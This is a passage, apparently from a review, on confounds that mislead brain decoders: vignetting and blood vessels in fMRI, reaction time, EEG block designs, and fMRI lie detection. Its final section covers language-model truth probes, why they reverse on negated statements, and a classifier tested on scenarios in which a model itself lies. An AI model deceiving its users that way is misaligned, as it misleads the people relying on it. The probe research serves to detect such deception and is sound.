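Their predictions for single voxels were less impressive. In a separate session, they had measured which part of the visual field each voxel responds to, and they used the model's output for that part to predict the voxel's preferred orientation. The circular correlation with the measured preference was 0.26 for rings and 0.20 for wedges. Noise in either session and the simplicity of the model would both lower these figures, but nobody can say by how much without an estimate of the highest correlation the noise allows. One of the paper's reviewers, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, objected that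 even a terrible model can explain a minuscule share of the data with high statistical significance. After another reviewer raised a similar doubt, Roth, Heeger and Merriam deleted a sentence that called vignetting "a primary source" of the coarse bias. They still conclude in the published paper that vignetting is the predominant source of orientation information in fMRI with voxels of 1 mm or larger.

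The reversal of the decoders supports that conclusion much better than the correlations do. Even so, the modulators filled the whole pattern with changes in contrast. The experiment shows that vignetting can dominate under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the signal vignetting produces when someone looks at a plain grating in a wide ring.

The reversal also does not establish how the edge acts. Stimulation outside a V1 neuron's receptive field (the part of the visual field to which it responds) suppresses its response, and for many neurons the suppression is stronger from the two ends of the receptive field than from its sides. Near an edge there is less surrounding pattern, so the suppression weakens, and it may weaken most for neurons whose preferred stripes cross the edge at a right angle. This would also produce a radial bias in a ring, and the bias should change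 with the modulator. Roth, Heeger and Merriam mention this effect as a possible further contribution, and under either explanation the orientation preference depends on the frame.

The researchers found no sign of a columnar signal. Smaller voxels should strengthen such a signal because each voxel mixes fewer columns. Voxel size should have little effect on a signal from the picture's edge, because neighbouring neurons respond to nearly the same piece of edge. Shrinking the voxels to 0.9 mm did not change the result. The researchers acknowledge that a columnar signal might exist but be too weak to detect beside the vignetting.

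Vignetting may also explain why some voxels preferred tangential gratings, which had been some of the better evidence for columns. Alink and colleagues used pictures with extra edges running towards the centre as well as circular borders, and the two kinds of edge together should produce a mixture of radial and tangential preferences. Kriegeskorte, who had worked on those experiments, thought the reasoning made sense but wanted a simulation to check the size of the effect. The paper doesn't contain one, so the explanation is plausible but not yet quantified.

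### Why blurring the edge did not remove the confound

In 2011, Freeman and colleagues blurred the ring's edges as a control. The contrast rose gradually from zero at 2° from the centre of gaze to its full value at 7°, then fell back to zero at 12°. The radial map remained even though the ring had no visible edge, so they concluded that the edges did not produce the map.

But the equations above contain no edge, so they also apply to the blurred ring. Along any radius, the ring's contrast follows ½(1 + cos 2πgx) for one full cycle, which is 10° long, so g is 0.1 cycles per degree. The stripes had a frequency of 0.5 cycles per degree. For tangential stripes, the new components are at 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20% away from the original frequency. For radial stripes, they are at 0.51, only 2% away, and are tilted by 11°. These figures are approximate because they treat the ring as locally straight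 and the cycle as repeating. Neurons that respond to a limited range of frequencies around 0.5 would still respond more to the radial stripes.

The blur makes the change in contrast more gradual but stretches it over the whole width of the ring, spreading the effect over a larger part of the visual field. To confirm this, Roth, Heeger and Merriam included modulators whose contrast varied as a smooth wave with no edges. These produced about as much vignetting as the hard-edged ones. The 2011 control had removed the visible edge but kept the change in contrast that causes vignetting.

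Heeger and Merriam co-wrote both papers, and Kriegeskorte complained that in the draft of the later one they asked other researchers to reinterpret their work but apparently exempted the 2011 study. They replied that vignetting is a coarse-scale effect and so agrees with their claim that decoders rely on maps instead of columns. That is fair, but in 2011 they had also discussed the map as a property of the visual system, perhaps partly inherited from the retina. After the experiment with rings and wedges, the map was no longer good evidence for any such property.

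### Decoding away from the edge

Carlson's own group had meanwhile found reasons to doubt that edges explain everything. In *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding*, Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017) located each voxel's receptive field relative to a large ring-shaped grating, then measured how well they could decode orientation from voxels that responded to different parts of it. If decoders depend on edges, accuracy should peak at both the inner and outer edges. It peaked near the inner edge, towards the centre of gaze, but not near the outer one, and orientation was decodable across the whole stimulus. The voxels the decoder weighted most heavily were scattered almost at random, with a modest bias towards the centre.

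In their response to the reviewers, Roth, Heeger and Merriam argued that this kind of test can't exclude vignetting. A voxel's receptive field may have long, faint tails, so a voxel centred well inside the ring can still respond slightly to the edge, and decoders are good at combining slight responses. A grating that fills the screen wouldn't help, because the screen has an edge too. Selecting voxels that show no response to the edge wouldn't help either, because they may have a response too small to detect.

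Each of these points is reasonable, but together they make vignetting very hard to refute with gratings. They also leave the missing outer peak unexplained. Receptive fields are larger further from the centre of gaze, which might flatten a peak there, but we would need to simulate Wardle's experiment to know whether they flatten it enough.

### Modelling the confound instead of removing it

When every picture has a frame, the alternative is to calculate the frame's expected effect and check whether any orientation preference remains. Roth and colleagues took this approach in a 2022 study of responses to natural scenes. For each V1 voxel, they fitted two models to half of the photographs and tested them on the other half. The constrained model had seven filters for different spatial frequencies, each summed equally over all orientations, so it could reproduce vignetting but had no orientation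 tuning. The full model had 56 filters, with separate weights for eight orientations at each frequency.

On average, the full model explained 3.11% of the variance in the test data and the constrained model explained 3.10%, so the extra weights added almost nothing. The constrained model's median was slightly higher. However, the full model, with 57 parameters, will overfit a noisy voxel more than the constrained model, with 8, and its relative performance was better in voxels with cleaner signals. When the researchers used the fitted full model to simulate each voxel's response to gratings, the preferred orientations formed the mostly radial map described earlier.

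To check that vignetting hadn't produced this map, they subtracted everything the constrained model could explain and fitted the full model to the remainder. This gave a nearly identical map. When they fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions instead, the preferences had no discernible organisation.

This is the best evidence so far that fMRI signals from V1 contain a coarse orientation preference beyond vignetting, but it depends on the model having captured vignetting correctly. The photographs appeared in a square frame on a grey screen. The model included the frame but not effects such as uneven suppression. Any vignetting it missed would favour horizontal stripes near the left and right sides of the frame and vertical stripes near the top and bottom. That is a radial preference concentrated along the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre of gaze, where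 Roth and colleagues found the map to be strongest. They suggest instead that V1 has a second preference, for horizontal and vertical, or that the radial preference of its neurons is stronger along those lines.

They write in the abstract that the findings settle a long-standing debate, but they are more cautious in the discussion. They trained no decoder, so they didn't directly test which signals a decoder uses. They think coarse and fine signals probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the scanner and the stimulus. They also found no evidence for the vertical preference that had seemed to explain the decoding of spirals, but the data near the centre of gaze were too noisy to rule it out.

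### A confounded decoder does not show that the target is absent

The results with natural scenes suggest that fMRI does carry information about orientation tuning in V1 and that vignetting had hidden it, although the results with rings and wedges alone might suggest that it carries none. A decoder can follow the confound even when the target is also decodable, as with the secret bit in Jayabahu's experiment. Recordings from single neurons in animals had established decades earlier that V1 neurons are tuned to orientation, so nobody needed the decoder to show this.

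Vignetting is a bigger problem when a decoder provides much of the evidence. The lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) relays signals from the eye to V1, and researchers have long debated whether its neurons are tuned to orientation. In 2015 Ling and colleagues decoded orientation from the human LGN with fMRI, using gratings in a ring. Roth, Heeger and Merriam point out that vignetting could produce that result even if no neuron there is tuned to orientation. They extend the argument to a 2016 experiment on mice in which the grating filled the screen, because mouse receptive fields are so large that many may have overlapped the screen's edges. If they are right, these two experiments are much weaker evidence for orientation tuning, but Roth and colleagues also cite several other lines of evidence that some LGN neurons are tuned to orientation.

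The same question has come up for the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain. *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model* simulates neurons with circular receptive fields, which cannot prefer any orientation by themselves. The simulated neurons still showed orientation preferences when tested with gratings and with single bars that met the edge of the display. Replacing gratings with bars, a common stimulus for measuring orientation tuning, would therefore not avoid the problem.

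### What survives for attention and memory

Many decoding experiments in V1 used orientation as a label that a decoder could recover, in order to study something other than how neurons encode orientation. De Lange and colleagues (2018), in a commentary titled *Vision*, note that the conclusions of the two original 2005 studies don't directly depend on the mixture of coarse and fine signals.

In Kamitani and Tong's attention experiment, both gratings were on the screen in the same aperture whichever one the person attended to, so the aperture can't explain a difference between the two conditions. Attention may have strengthened a pattern that arises at the edge of the attended grating, but that would still be an effect of attention. Haynes and Rees decoded the orientation of gratings that people could not consciously see. Even if their decoder picked up vignetting, V1 activity still varied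 with a property of the unseen gratings.

The argument also applies to working memory. In 2009 Harrison and Tong showed people two gratings, told them which one to remember, and decoded its orientation from early visual areas while the screen was blank. Their gratings were also shown in a ring, but there was no edge on the screen during the delay, and people had seen both gratings whichever one they were remembering. So the finding still holds that these areas carry information about the remembered grating, even if the decoder picked up something other than the activity of orientation columns.

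Vignetting can still undermine claims about the tuning itself, because it can change the shape of the response curve. Researchers rely on that shape when they use the same voxels to estimate how sharply V1 neurons are tuned, or whether attention sharpens that tuning.

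## How have blood vessels, reaction times and task design misled brain decoders?

Vignetting comes from the picture on the screen, so an experimenter can try a different picture, but the blood supply is harder to change. fMRI measures the oxygen in the blood flowing around neurons.

### What a vein brings into a voxel

When a patch of cortex becomes active, surplus oxygen leaves it through capillaries and small veins, which drain into larger veins at the surface. A voxel containing part of a vein therefore picks up a signal from the tissue upstream, some of which may lie in other voxels.

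A vein can also have a stronger preference than the tissue around it. In the earlier example, a voxel of 25 columns responded less than 3% more to a left-tilted grating than to a right-tilted one. Suppose a small vein drains only five of those columns, four of which prefer left. If each column again responds with 2 units to its preferred tilt and 1 to the other, the vein's signal is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 units for a left-tilted grating and 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 units for a right-tilted one. The first signal is 50% larger, and any voxel the vein passes through will pick up some of that preference, even if the voxel's own columns are balanced.

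In 2010, Kriegeskorte, Cusack and Bandettini computed how this flow could affect a single voxel, working out which tissue, active at one moment, would contribute to the voxel's signal in each of nine consecutive scans. The result is on a web page of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge. In the first scan, the signal came essentially from inside the voxel. By the ninth, it came from scattered patches of tissue around it. How far these patches extended depended on the speed of the blood and the time the scanner took to acquire a slice, but not on the size of the voxel. If the computation is right, smaller voxels alone won't locate the late part of the signal. The computation doesn't show how much of any real decoder's accuracy comes from displaced blood.

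Better evidence that signals from blood vessels can differ between stimuli comes from research on ocular dominance columns, groups of neurons in V1 that respond more to one eye than to the other. *Mechanisms underlying decoding at 7 T* (2010) used high-resolution fMRI to investigate how a decoder could identify which eye had received a stimulus. The columns carried this information, but so did broader structures in V1 and large blood vessels.

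The direct measurements of orientation preference in blood vessels come from cats. An abstract in Neuroscience News' *Mismatch of Vascular and Neural Responses Suggests Limits of FMRI* describes an experiment that measured the width of individual vessels and the speed of the blood in them under a microscope. Vessels within the upper layers of V1 responded selectively to orientation, and neighbouring arterioles (small arteries) that enter the cortex from the surface preferred different orientations. So a vessel can have an orientation preference, but arterioles deliver blood instead of draining it, and fMRI usually depends on oxygenation, which the experiment did not measure.

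The idea that veins explain orientation decoding in people is still a conjecture. Alink and colleagues proposed veins as a possible source of the voxels that went against the coarse map in V1, but they did not measure any. A vein's branches might by chance sample more columns of one preference, as in the example above. They also suggest that vessels might align with the columns as the cortex develops, so that particular veins drain columns of a particular preference. That would make some sense, because neurons with the same preference tend to need oxygen at the same time.

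A more recent study at 7 tesla, *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth*, compared the usual gradient-echo scans with spin-echo scans, which are less sensitive to large veins, and scans that measure blood volume. A decoder could tell which eye was stimulated from all three, most accurately from gradient echo. If it had relied on differences between the layers of the cortex, accuracy should have peaked in the deeper layer where signals from the two eyes are most separate. Instead, accuracy peaked near the middle and closely followed how repeatable the measurements were at each depth. The study concludes that columns are unlikely to be the main source, and that draining veins or voxels partly containing the fluid around the brain are more plausible. This is inferred only from how accuracy varied with depth, though, and gradient echo may have done best just because its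 signal was strongest.

A vein gets its preference from neurons, so a decoder that depends on veins still shows that neural activity differs between the stimuli. But it can't show that the neurons inside a voxel have that voxel's preference. If a vein drains a neighbouring area, the researcher may attribute the information to the wrong part of the brain.

### Accuracy has no sign

Differences in reaction time can also mislead a decoder. Suppose volunteers sort shapes by colour on some trials and by size on others, and a researcher wants to know whether a brain region represents the sorting rule. Some people will find sorting by colour harder and take longer over it, while others will be slower when sorting by size. Many regions respond more when a person takes longer to answer, so a decoder could identify the rule from activity that reflects only reaction time.

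A conventional fMRI analysis has some protection against confounds whose direction varies from person to person. It subtracts each person's average response under rule B from their average under rule A, then averages these differences across people, so differences in opposite directions tend to cancel. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that common decoding methods let in confounds that the conventional analysis removes.

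An example with two volunteers shows why. Anna is slower with rule A, and Ben is slower with rule B. The brain region contains no information about the rule itself, but its response rises by 1 unit when a person takes 100 milliseconds longer to answer. Single trials are normally distributed around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average response, rule A | Average response, rule B | Difference (A − B) | Decoder's accuracy |
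|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (100 ms slower with A) | 11 | 10 | +1 | 69% |
| Ben (100 ms slower with B) | 10 | 11 | −1 | 69% |
| Group average | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 69% |

The researcher trains a separate decoder for each person. Both decoders put the threshold at 10.5, but Anna's assigns high responses to rule A and Ben's assigns them to rule B. Each decoder is right 69% of the time, so the decoding analysis appears to show that the region represents the rule, while the conventional analysis finds nothing.

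A single decoder for both people would score 50% here, because no single threshold rule works for both Anna and Ben. Training across people is therefore a useful check, but a decoder may fail on a new person even when the information is real, because fine patterns differ from brain to brain.

Counterbalancing across people has the same weakness. An experimenter might ask half the volunteers to press a button for faces and the other half to press it for houses, so that the effect of the button averages out in a conventional analysis. But *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, points out that pressing a button produces its own brain signals, for example in motor areas, and these would correlate perfectly with the two conditions in each person. The experimenter has to vary the button's meaning within each person instead.

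In a passage quoted in a Discover blog post, Todd and colleagues limit their concern to the claim that a region represents some variable, and do not object to the claim that its activity can predict behaviour.

### What regression can remove, and what it removes by mistake

The obvious remedy is confound regression. For each voxel, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the response from reaction time, subtracts the prediction, and trains the decoder on what remains. When Todd and colleagues tried this kind of correction on data from a study of two task rules, the classifier became less accurate at distinguishing the rules.

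Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, then compared two ways of removing reaction time from their own data. With either method, they found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. So the problem that Todd and colleagues identified is real, but reaction time need not have produced every earlier result on rules. Woolgar and colleagues accept that decoders' sensitivity makes them less specific, but they don't think this is a reason to return to a less sensitive method.

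A drop in accuracy after regression is harder to interpret than it looks, because regression can also remove real information. Let X be +1 on trials with rule A and −1 on trials with rule B, equally often, and suppose a voxel really does carry the rule:

y = X + noise

Reaction time, z, has no effect on this voxel at all. But the person finds rule A harder, so z has a correlation of r with X. If z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the fitted slope of y on z is r, and the corrected signal is y − rz. The difference between the two rules was 2 before the correction. Afterwards it is:

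2(1 − r²)

The voxel keeps 64% of the difference at a correlation of 0.6, 19% at 0.9, and none at 1. The decoder gets worse even though it never used reaction time.

Estimating the slope from trials within each rule avoids this mistake. In the example that slope is zero, so the correction removes nothing. But when all the slow trials belong to one rule and all the fast ones to the other, reaction times hardly vary within a rule, and the data can't separate the two explanations. A straight-line correction can also remove too little. If the response levels off at long reaction times, the correction leaves a curved remainder that a decoder may still use.

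Fitting the line to all the trials before cross-validation can also distort the decoder's score. If reaction time almost coincides with the rule, the correction makes the average response across the whole dataset nearly equal for the two rules. The decoder can then score below chance, as it did with Görgen and colleagues' balanced design. The researcher can avoid this by fitting the line to the training trials alone and applying it unchanged to the test trials.

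### Forty kinds of object, or forty stretches of time

Reaction time might explain part of a decoder's accuracy. In a well-known study using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, a confound may have explained nearly all of it. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 for each of 40 kinds of object. In 2017 they reported a decoder that could identify the kind of object from about half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance.

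The researchers used a block design, showing all 50 photographs of one kind in a row for half a second each, then a blank screen for 10 seconds before the next kind. They trained the decoder on 80% of the photographs, used 10% to choose between models and tested it on the other 10%. If they split each block at random, about 96% of the test photographs came immediately before or after a training photograph with the same label. EEG signals drift slowly whatever a person is looking at, so a decoder could do very well by recognising when a recording was made.

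In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) found several signs of this in the original data. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, but the original type of network was still right 92.9% of the time when given a single millisecond of EEG, chosen at random from the time the photograph was on the screen. When they filtered out the slow fluctuations, the original code's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32%.

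They then recorded one person looking at the same photographs, first in blocks that each showed one kind and then in mixed order. Without filtering, a linear classifier scored 100% on the blocks. That classifier and four others performed at chance on the mixed photographs. But that result alone doesn't show what the decoders had been using, since mixing the photographs might also have weakened the brain's response to them.

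Li and colleagues ran a much more informative test on the mixed recording, which also had 40 runs of 50 photographs with pauses in between. They gave every photograph in a run the same arbitrary label, so the labels had nothing to do with what the person saw. The linear classifier again scored 100%.

The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, adds a test across separate runs with the same person. Accuracy fell to chance when the second run showed the kinds of object in a different order, but decoding from unfiltered data still had some success when the order was the same. Testing on a separate run is therefore not enough if that run repeats the order of the first.

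Spampinato and colleagues also trained a computer-vision system to reproduce the codes that their network derived from EEG, and described this as image recognition guided by the brain. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random numbers that were similar for photographs of the same kind of object. The resulting system was 95.9% accurate on a new set of images, compared with 94.9% for a standard system with no added codes. The random numbers worked because they labelled each kind of object, as the EEG codes had.

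The original team, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accept that slow drift had inflated their first result, but they still decoded the 40 kinds with about 50% accuracy after filtering. They argue that Li and colleagues created much of the drift by recording for more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, whereas the original team's sessions lasted about 4 minutes. Accuracy was only slightly above chance when they tested for drift in recordings of the blank screen between blocks, and when they repeated the experiment with mixed photographs and arbitrary labels.

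The objection about session length is fair, and drift may well have been stronger in the new recordings, but the 50% still comes from test photographs in the same blocks as the training photographs. Filtering doesn't necessarily remove every trace of a block. After Li and colleagues filtered their mixed recording, one network still reached 47.7% on the arbitrary labels. Palazzo and colleagues also got chance accuracy with mixed photographs and the correct labels. They say the mixed design suppressed the brain's response, but that leaves them with no usable result from a design that separates the object from the time it was shown.

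Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, collected far more data to test whether photographs shown in random order could be decoded at all. One man viewed 40,000 photographs, 1,000 of each kind, in ten sessions over about half a year. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 2 seconds, followed by a pause. Every run showed a clear average response to the pictures, so he was evidently looking at them. The best of eight classifiers was right 7.0% of the time. The type of network that had originally scored 82.9% got 2.2%.

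EEG therefore does carry some information about the kind of object, but much less than the block design suggested. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the task is infeasible with the standard methods of the time. They tested only one person in that experiment, so the exact figure may not apply to others. They explain the earlier success by arguing that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", so a decoder can use timing to identify the kind of object whenever each kind has its own time slot.

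The same problem can show up in a decoder's mistakes. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a decoder of imagined handwriting often confused letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g. A handwriting decoder would more naturally confuse letters with similar pen strokes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were also close in time.

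Mixing the order of the stimuli doesn't remove every shortcut. If the same photograph of a dog appears in both training and test trials, a decoder can recognise the brain's response to that photograph without having learned anything general about dogs. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) compared accuracy with and without this overlap, and every model it tested scored higher on average with it.

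### Lying, or only being selfish

A better trial schedule can't remove a confound that is part of the behaviour. People usually lie to get something, so a decoder trained to detect lies may instead detect the pursuit of gain. In many earlier experiments, researchers told people when to lie, so the label coincided with an instruction. Truth probes share this problem.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let people choose whether to lie. Each of 33 volunteers in an fMRI scanner saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $10 for the volunteer and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner chose between them without seeing the amounts, relying on a message from the volunteer. In the deception task, the message made a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", so recommending the selfish option meant lying.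 In the control task, the volunteer could write only "I prefer that you choose option A" or the equivalent for B. The players and payoffs were the same, but volunteers could now recommend the selfish option without lying.

The researchers averaged each person's brain activity over lies and over truths, then tested whether a decoder trained on the other volunteers could tell which average was which. It was right for 26 of the 33 volunteers (78.8%). The same decoder also separated selfish from generous choices in 23 of them (69.7%) in the control task, where nobody lied. The difference between the two results is not statistically significant.

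Results for single trials were much weaker but showed the same pattern. The decoder's AUROC was 0.566 for lies against truths and 0.554 for selfish against generous choices. It performed at chance when separating lies from choices that were selfish but not deceptive.

Regressing the control-task choices out of the deception data didn't solve the problem, because it reduced the confound only by making the decoder worse at detecting lies. Lee and colleagues had more success by changing the decoder's weights. Let w be the list of weights, one for each voxel, and let c be a list showing how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfishness in the control task. The adjusted weights are:

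w′ = w − ((w · c) / (c · c)) c

Freeman and colleagues used the same operation to subtract a wave from a voxel's signal. Here the operation makes w′ · c = 0, so the decoder's output no longer varies linearly with selfishness in the control data used for the adjustment. Lee and colleagues call the method dual-goal tuning. In volunteers whose data were not used in training, the correlation with selfish choices almost disappeared, while the AUROC for distinguishing lies from truths fell only from 0.566 to 0.560.

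The adjusted decoder could also separate lies from selfish choices that weren't lies, with an AUROC of 0.533. This is statistically significant but far too low for judging individual statements. The two kinds of choice also come from different tasks with differently worded messages, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

The adjustment changed which parts of the brain appeared to be involved. The left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, had predicted lies well but no longer did so significantly. The superior frontal gyrus still predicted them, which suggests that it carries some signal the control task doesn't share. That signal could still be something other than deception, such as guilt or fear of disapproval. People may feel these when they send a false message but not when they openly state a selfish preference in the control task, in which case adjusting for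 that task can't remove their effect.

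## Why do some truth probes reverse on negated sentences?

Lee and colleagues had to invent a second task to separate lying from selfishness. A researcher with a truth probe can run a similar check with much less effort by adding the word "not" to the test sentences. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" share nearly all their words but have opposite truth values. Several early truth probes were wrong more often than right on negated sentences.

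### Learning truth with labels and without

Azaria and Mitchell, whose 2023 probe is one of the earliest, assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. About half were true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and half false ("The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran the statements through two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations at five layers between the middle and end of each model. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict the labels on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned something about cities would fail on animals. But nearly all the statements in every set were affirmative, so this test could not show how the probe would handle negation.

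Labels are also a limitation in themselves, since people can only label statements whose truth they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", and looks for a direction in the activations that treats the two answers as opposites. A statement and its negation can serve as the pair instead. If the probe outputs p₊ for one member of the pair and p₋ for the other, training minimises the average of:

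(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term penalises outputs near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

The formula doesn't include whether a sentence is true, so a probe that has every answer backwards has the same loss as one that has every answer right. Researchers therefore choose whichever way round is more accurate, which means the accuracy can't fall below 50%. A probe can also reach a loss of exactly zero by outputting 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the two groups separately, subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by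 its standard deviation. They reported accuracies often above 80%, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model they tested with the same basic design as the GPT and Llama models.

### The negation test

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. For the labelled method, they trained ten probes for each test and kept the best. They then negated some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements about science and companies, so that about half the negated statements were true.

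| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | Affirmative, other subjects | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Science, negated | Affirmative, other subjects | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, negated | All affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | Affirmative, other subjects | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
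| Companies, negated | Affirmative, other subjects | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated | All affirmative, plus negated science | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements scored below 50% on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked this feature would call every negated statement false and score about 50%, so the feature can't fully explain a score of 37%, which requires a tendency towards the wrong answer.

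A variable that would produce this is whether the statement would be true with the "not" taken out. For an affirmative statement this is the same as truth, and for a negated one it is the opposite. A probe that read only this variable, and read it as well on the negated science statements as on the affirmative ones, would be right 17% to 19% of the time. The actual scores of 37% to 41% are about halfway between that and chance, so the reversal was partial. (Or it only looks partial. If "not" shifts all the scores relative to the old threshold, accuracy moves towards 50% even when their order is completely reversed, and Levinstein and Herrmann reported accuracy, not AUROC.)

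The CCS probes failed in another way. They had very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the reported probe tracked polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), which normalisation was meant to prevent. Its output averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true.

That should be difficult for a linear probe, because normalisation gives its weighted sums the same average in both groups. The probes in the reported results had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use other differences between the groups, such as the shape of their spread. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other set-ups they tried. At layer 52, the probe achieved its low loss in some way that matched neither polarity nor truth.

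### Two directions instead of one

Probes trained on affirmative statements can't have learned polarity itself, which hardly varied in their training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure differently. They found that true and false statements separate along one direction when the statements are affirmative and along another when they are negated. Both of these directions are mixtures of the same two components, a general truth direction and one whose meaning depends on polarity. In symbols, the activation for a statement is roughly:

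a = μ + τg + τps

Here μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and s is the polarity-sensitive one. (Bürger and colleagues call them t_G and t_P.)

The product τp is the truth value that a statement would have without its "not". It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for both "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". This is the same variable that would explain scores below chance.

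The formula becomes μ + τ(g + s) for affirmative statements and μ + τ(g − s) for negated ones. If the training set contains only affirmative statements, τ and τp are always equal. This is perfect aliasing, as on the ally trials in Jayabahu's experiment. Nothing in the data favors g over s, so the probe will use both and point along g + s.

Suppose that g and s are at right angles to each other, that g has a length of 1 and that s has a length of 1.5. The probe's score for a statement, measured from the average, is the dot product of g + s with the activation. For a true affirmative statement this is:

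(g + s) · (g + s) = 1² + 1.5² = 3.25

A false one scores −3.25, so the gap between true and false is +6.5. For a true negated statement the score is:

(g + s) · (g − s) = 1² − 1.5² = −1.25

A false negation scores +1.25, so the gap is −2.5. The probe ranks false negations above true ones, even though g is still in the activations and points the same way as before.

For any lengths of g and s, the gap on negations is 2(|g|² − |s|²), so the probe reverses only if s is longer than g.

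| Length of g | Length of s | Gap on affirmatives | Gap on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +6.5 | −2.5 |

The same probe can therefore pass the negation test, score at chance or give reversed answers, depending on the balance between two components that the training data doesn't separate. In the top row, it passes while still relying partly on s. As with the 90-degree error in V1 when decoders trained with rings were tested with wedges, the reversal occurs because the new test material flips the sign of a signal that the decoder depends on.

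With negated statements in the data, the two components are easy to recover. The average for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2(g + s) for affirmatives and 2(g − s) for negations. Adding these two differences gives 4g, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4s.

### Training on both polarities

Balancing the training set prevents the reversal. If the set has as many negated statements as affirmative ones, and half of each are true, s cancels out of the average difference between true and false statements, and the probe points along g.

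A probe along g avoids the reversal but is less accurate on affirmative statements. If s is 1.5 in the example and we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the probe along g + s is right on 96% of affirmative statements and 24% of negated ones, while the probe along g is right on 84% of both. The confounded probe therefore looks better when tested only on affirmative statements, as the colour-reading network did on its training images.

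Levinstein and Herrmann tested this repair only weakly. When they tested their probes on negated science statements, the training data had 550 negated statements about companies and roughly 16,000 affirmative statements, so only about 3% were negated. In the worked example, a probe built from the average difference between true and false statements in such a mixture would still have a gap of −2.2 on negations. Their nonlinear probes did somewhat better, with 53% to 60% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but they doubted that any labelled dataset could separate truth from everything that correlates with it.

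Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), uses both affirmative and negated statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe its steps in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Least squares finds the direction that best predicts the truth labels. Logistic regression then finds a direction that separates affirmative statements from negated ones. A final classifier uses only each statement's position along these two directions, so it can correct for a shift that "not" produces in all the scores.

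The published abstract gives an accuracy of 94% both on simple factual statements and on lies that the model itself produced. For the lies, Bürger and colleagues used 52 scenarios from earlier work in which a model says something false after reading some background. The accuracy on lies differs between sources, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number. The conference abstract gives 82%, while Bürger's summary of the work gives 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

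Balancing polarity removes one alias, but there could be many more. In the discussion under Bürger's summary, a reader asked whether g might itself be a mixture, for example of truth and a component that flips when the text is in French. If all the training statements are in English, that component agrees with truth in every case, just as s did when all the statements were affirmative. Bürger conceded that this can't be ruled out, but pointed to the classifier's success on unseen topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios. That success is decent evidence against the mixtures that those tests would have exposed.

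### The balance changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

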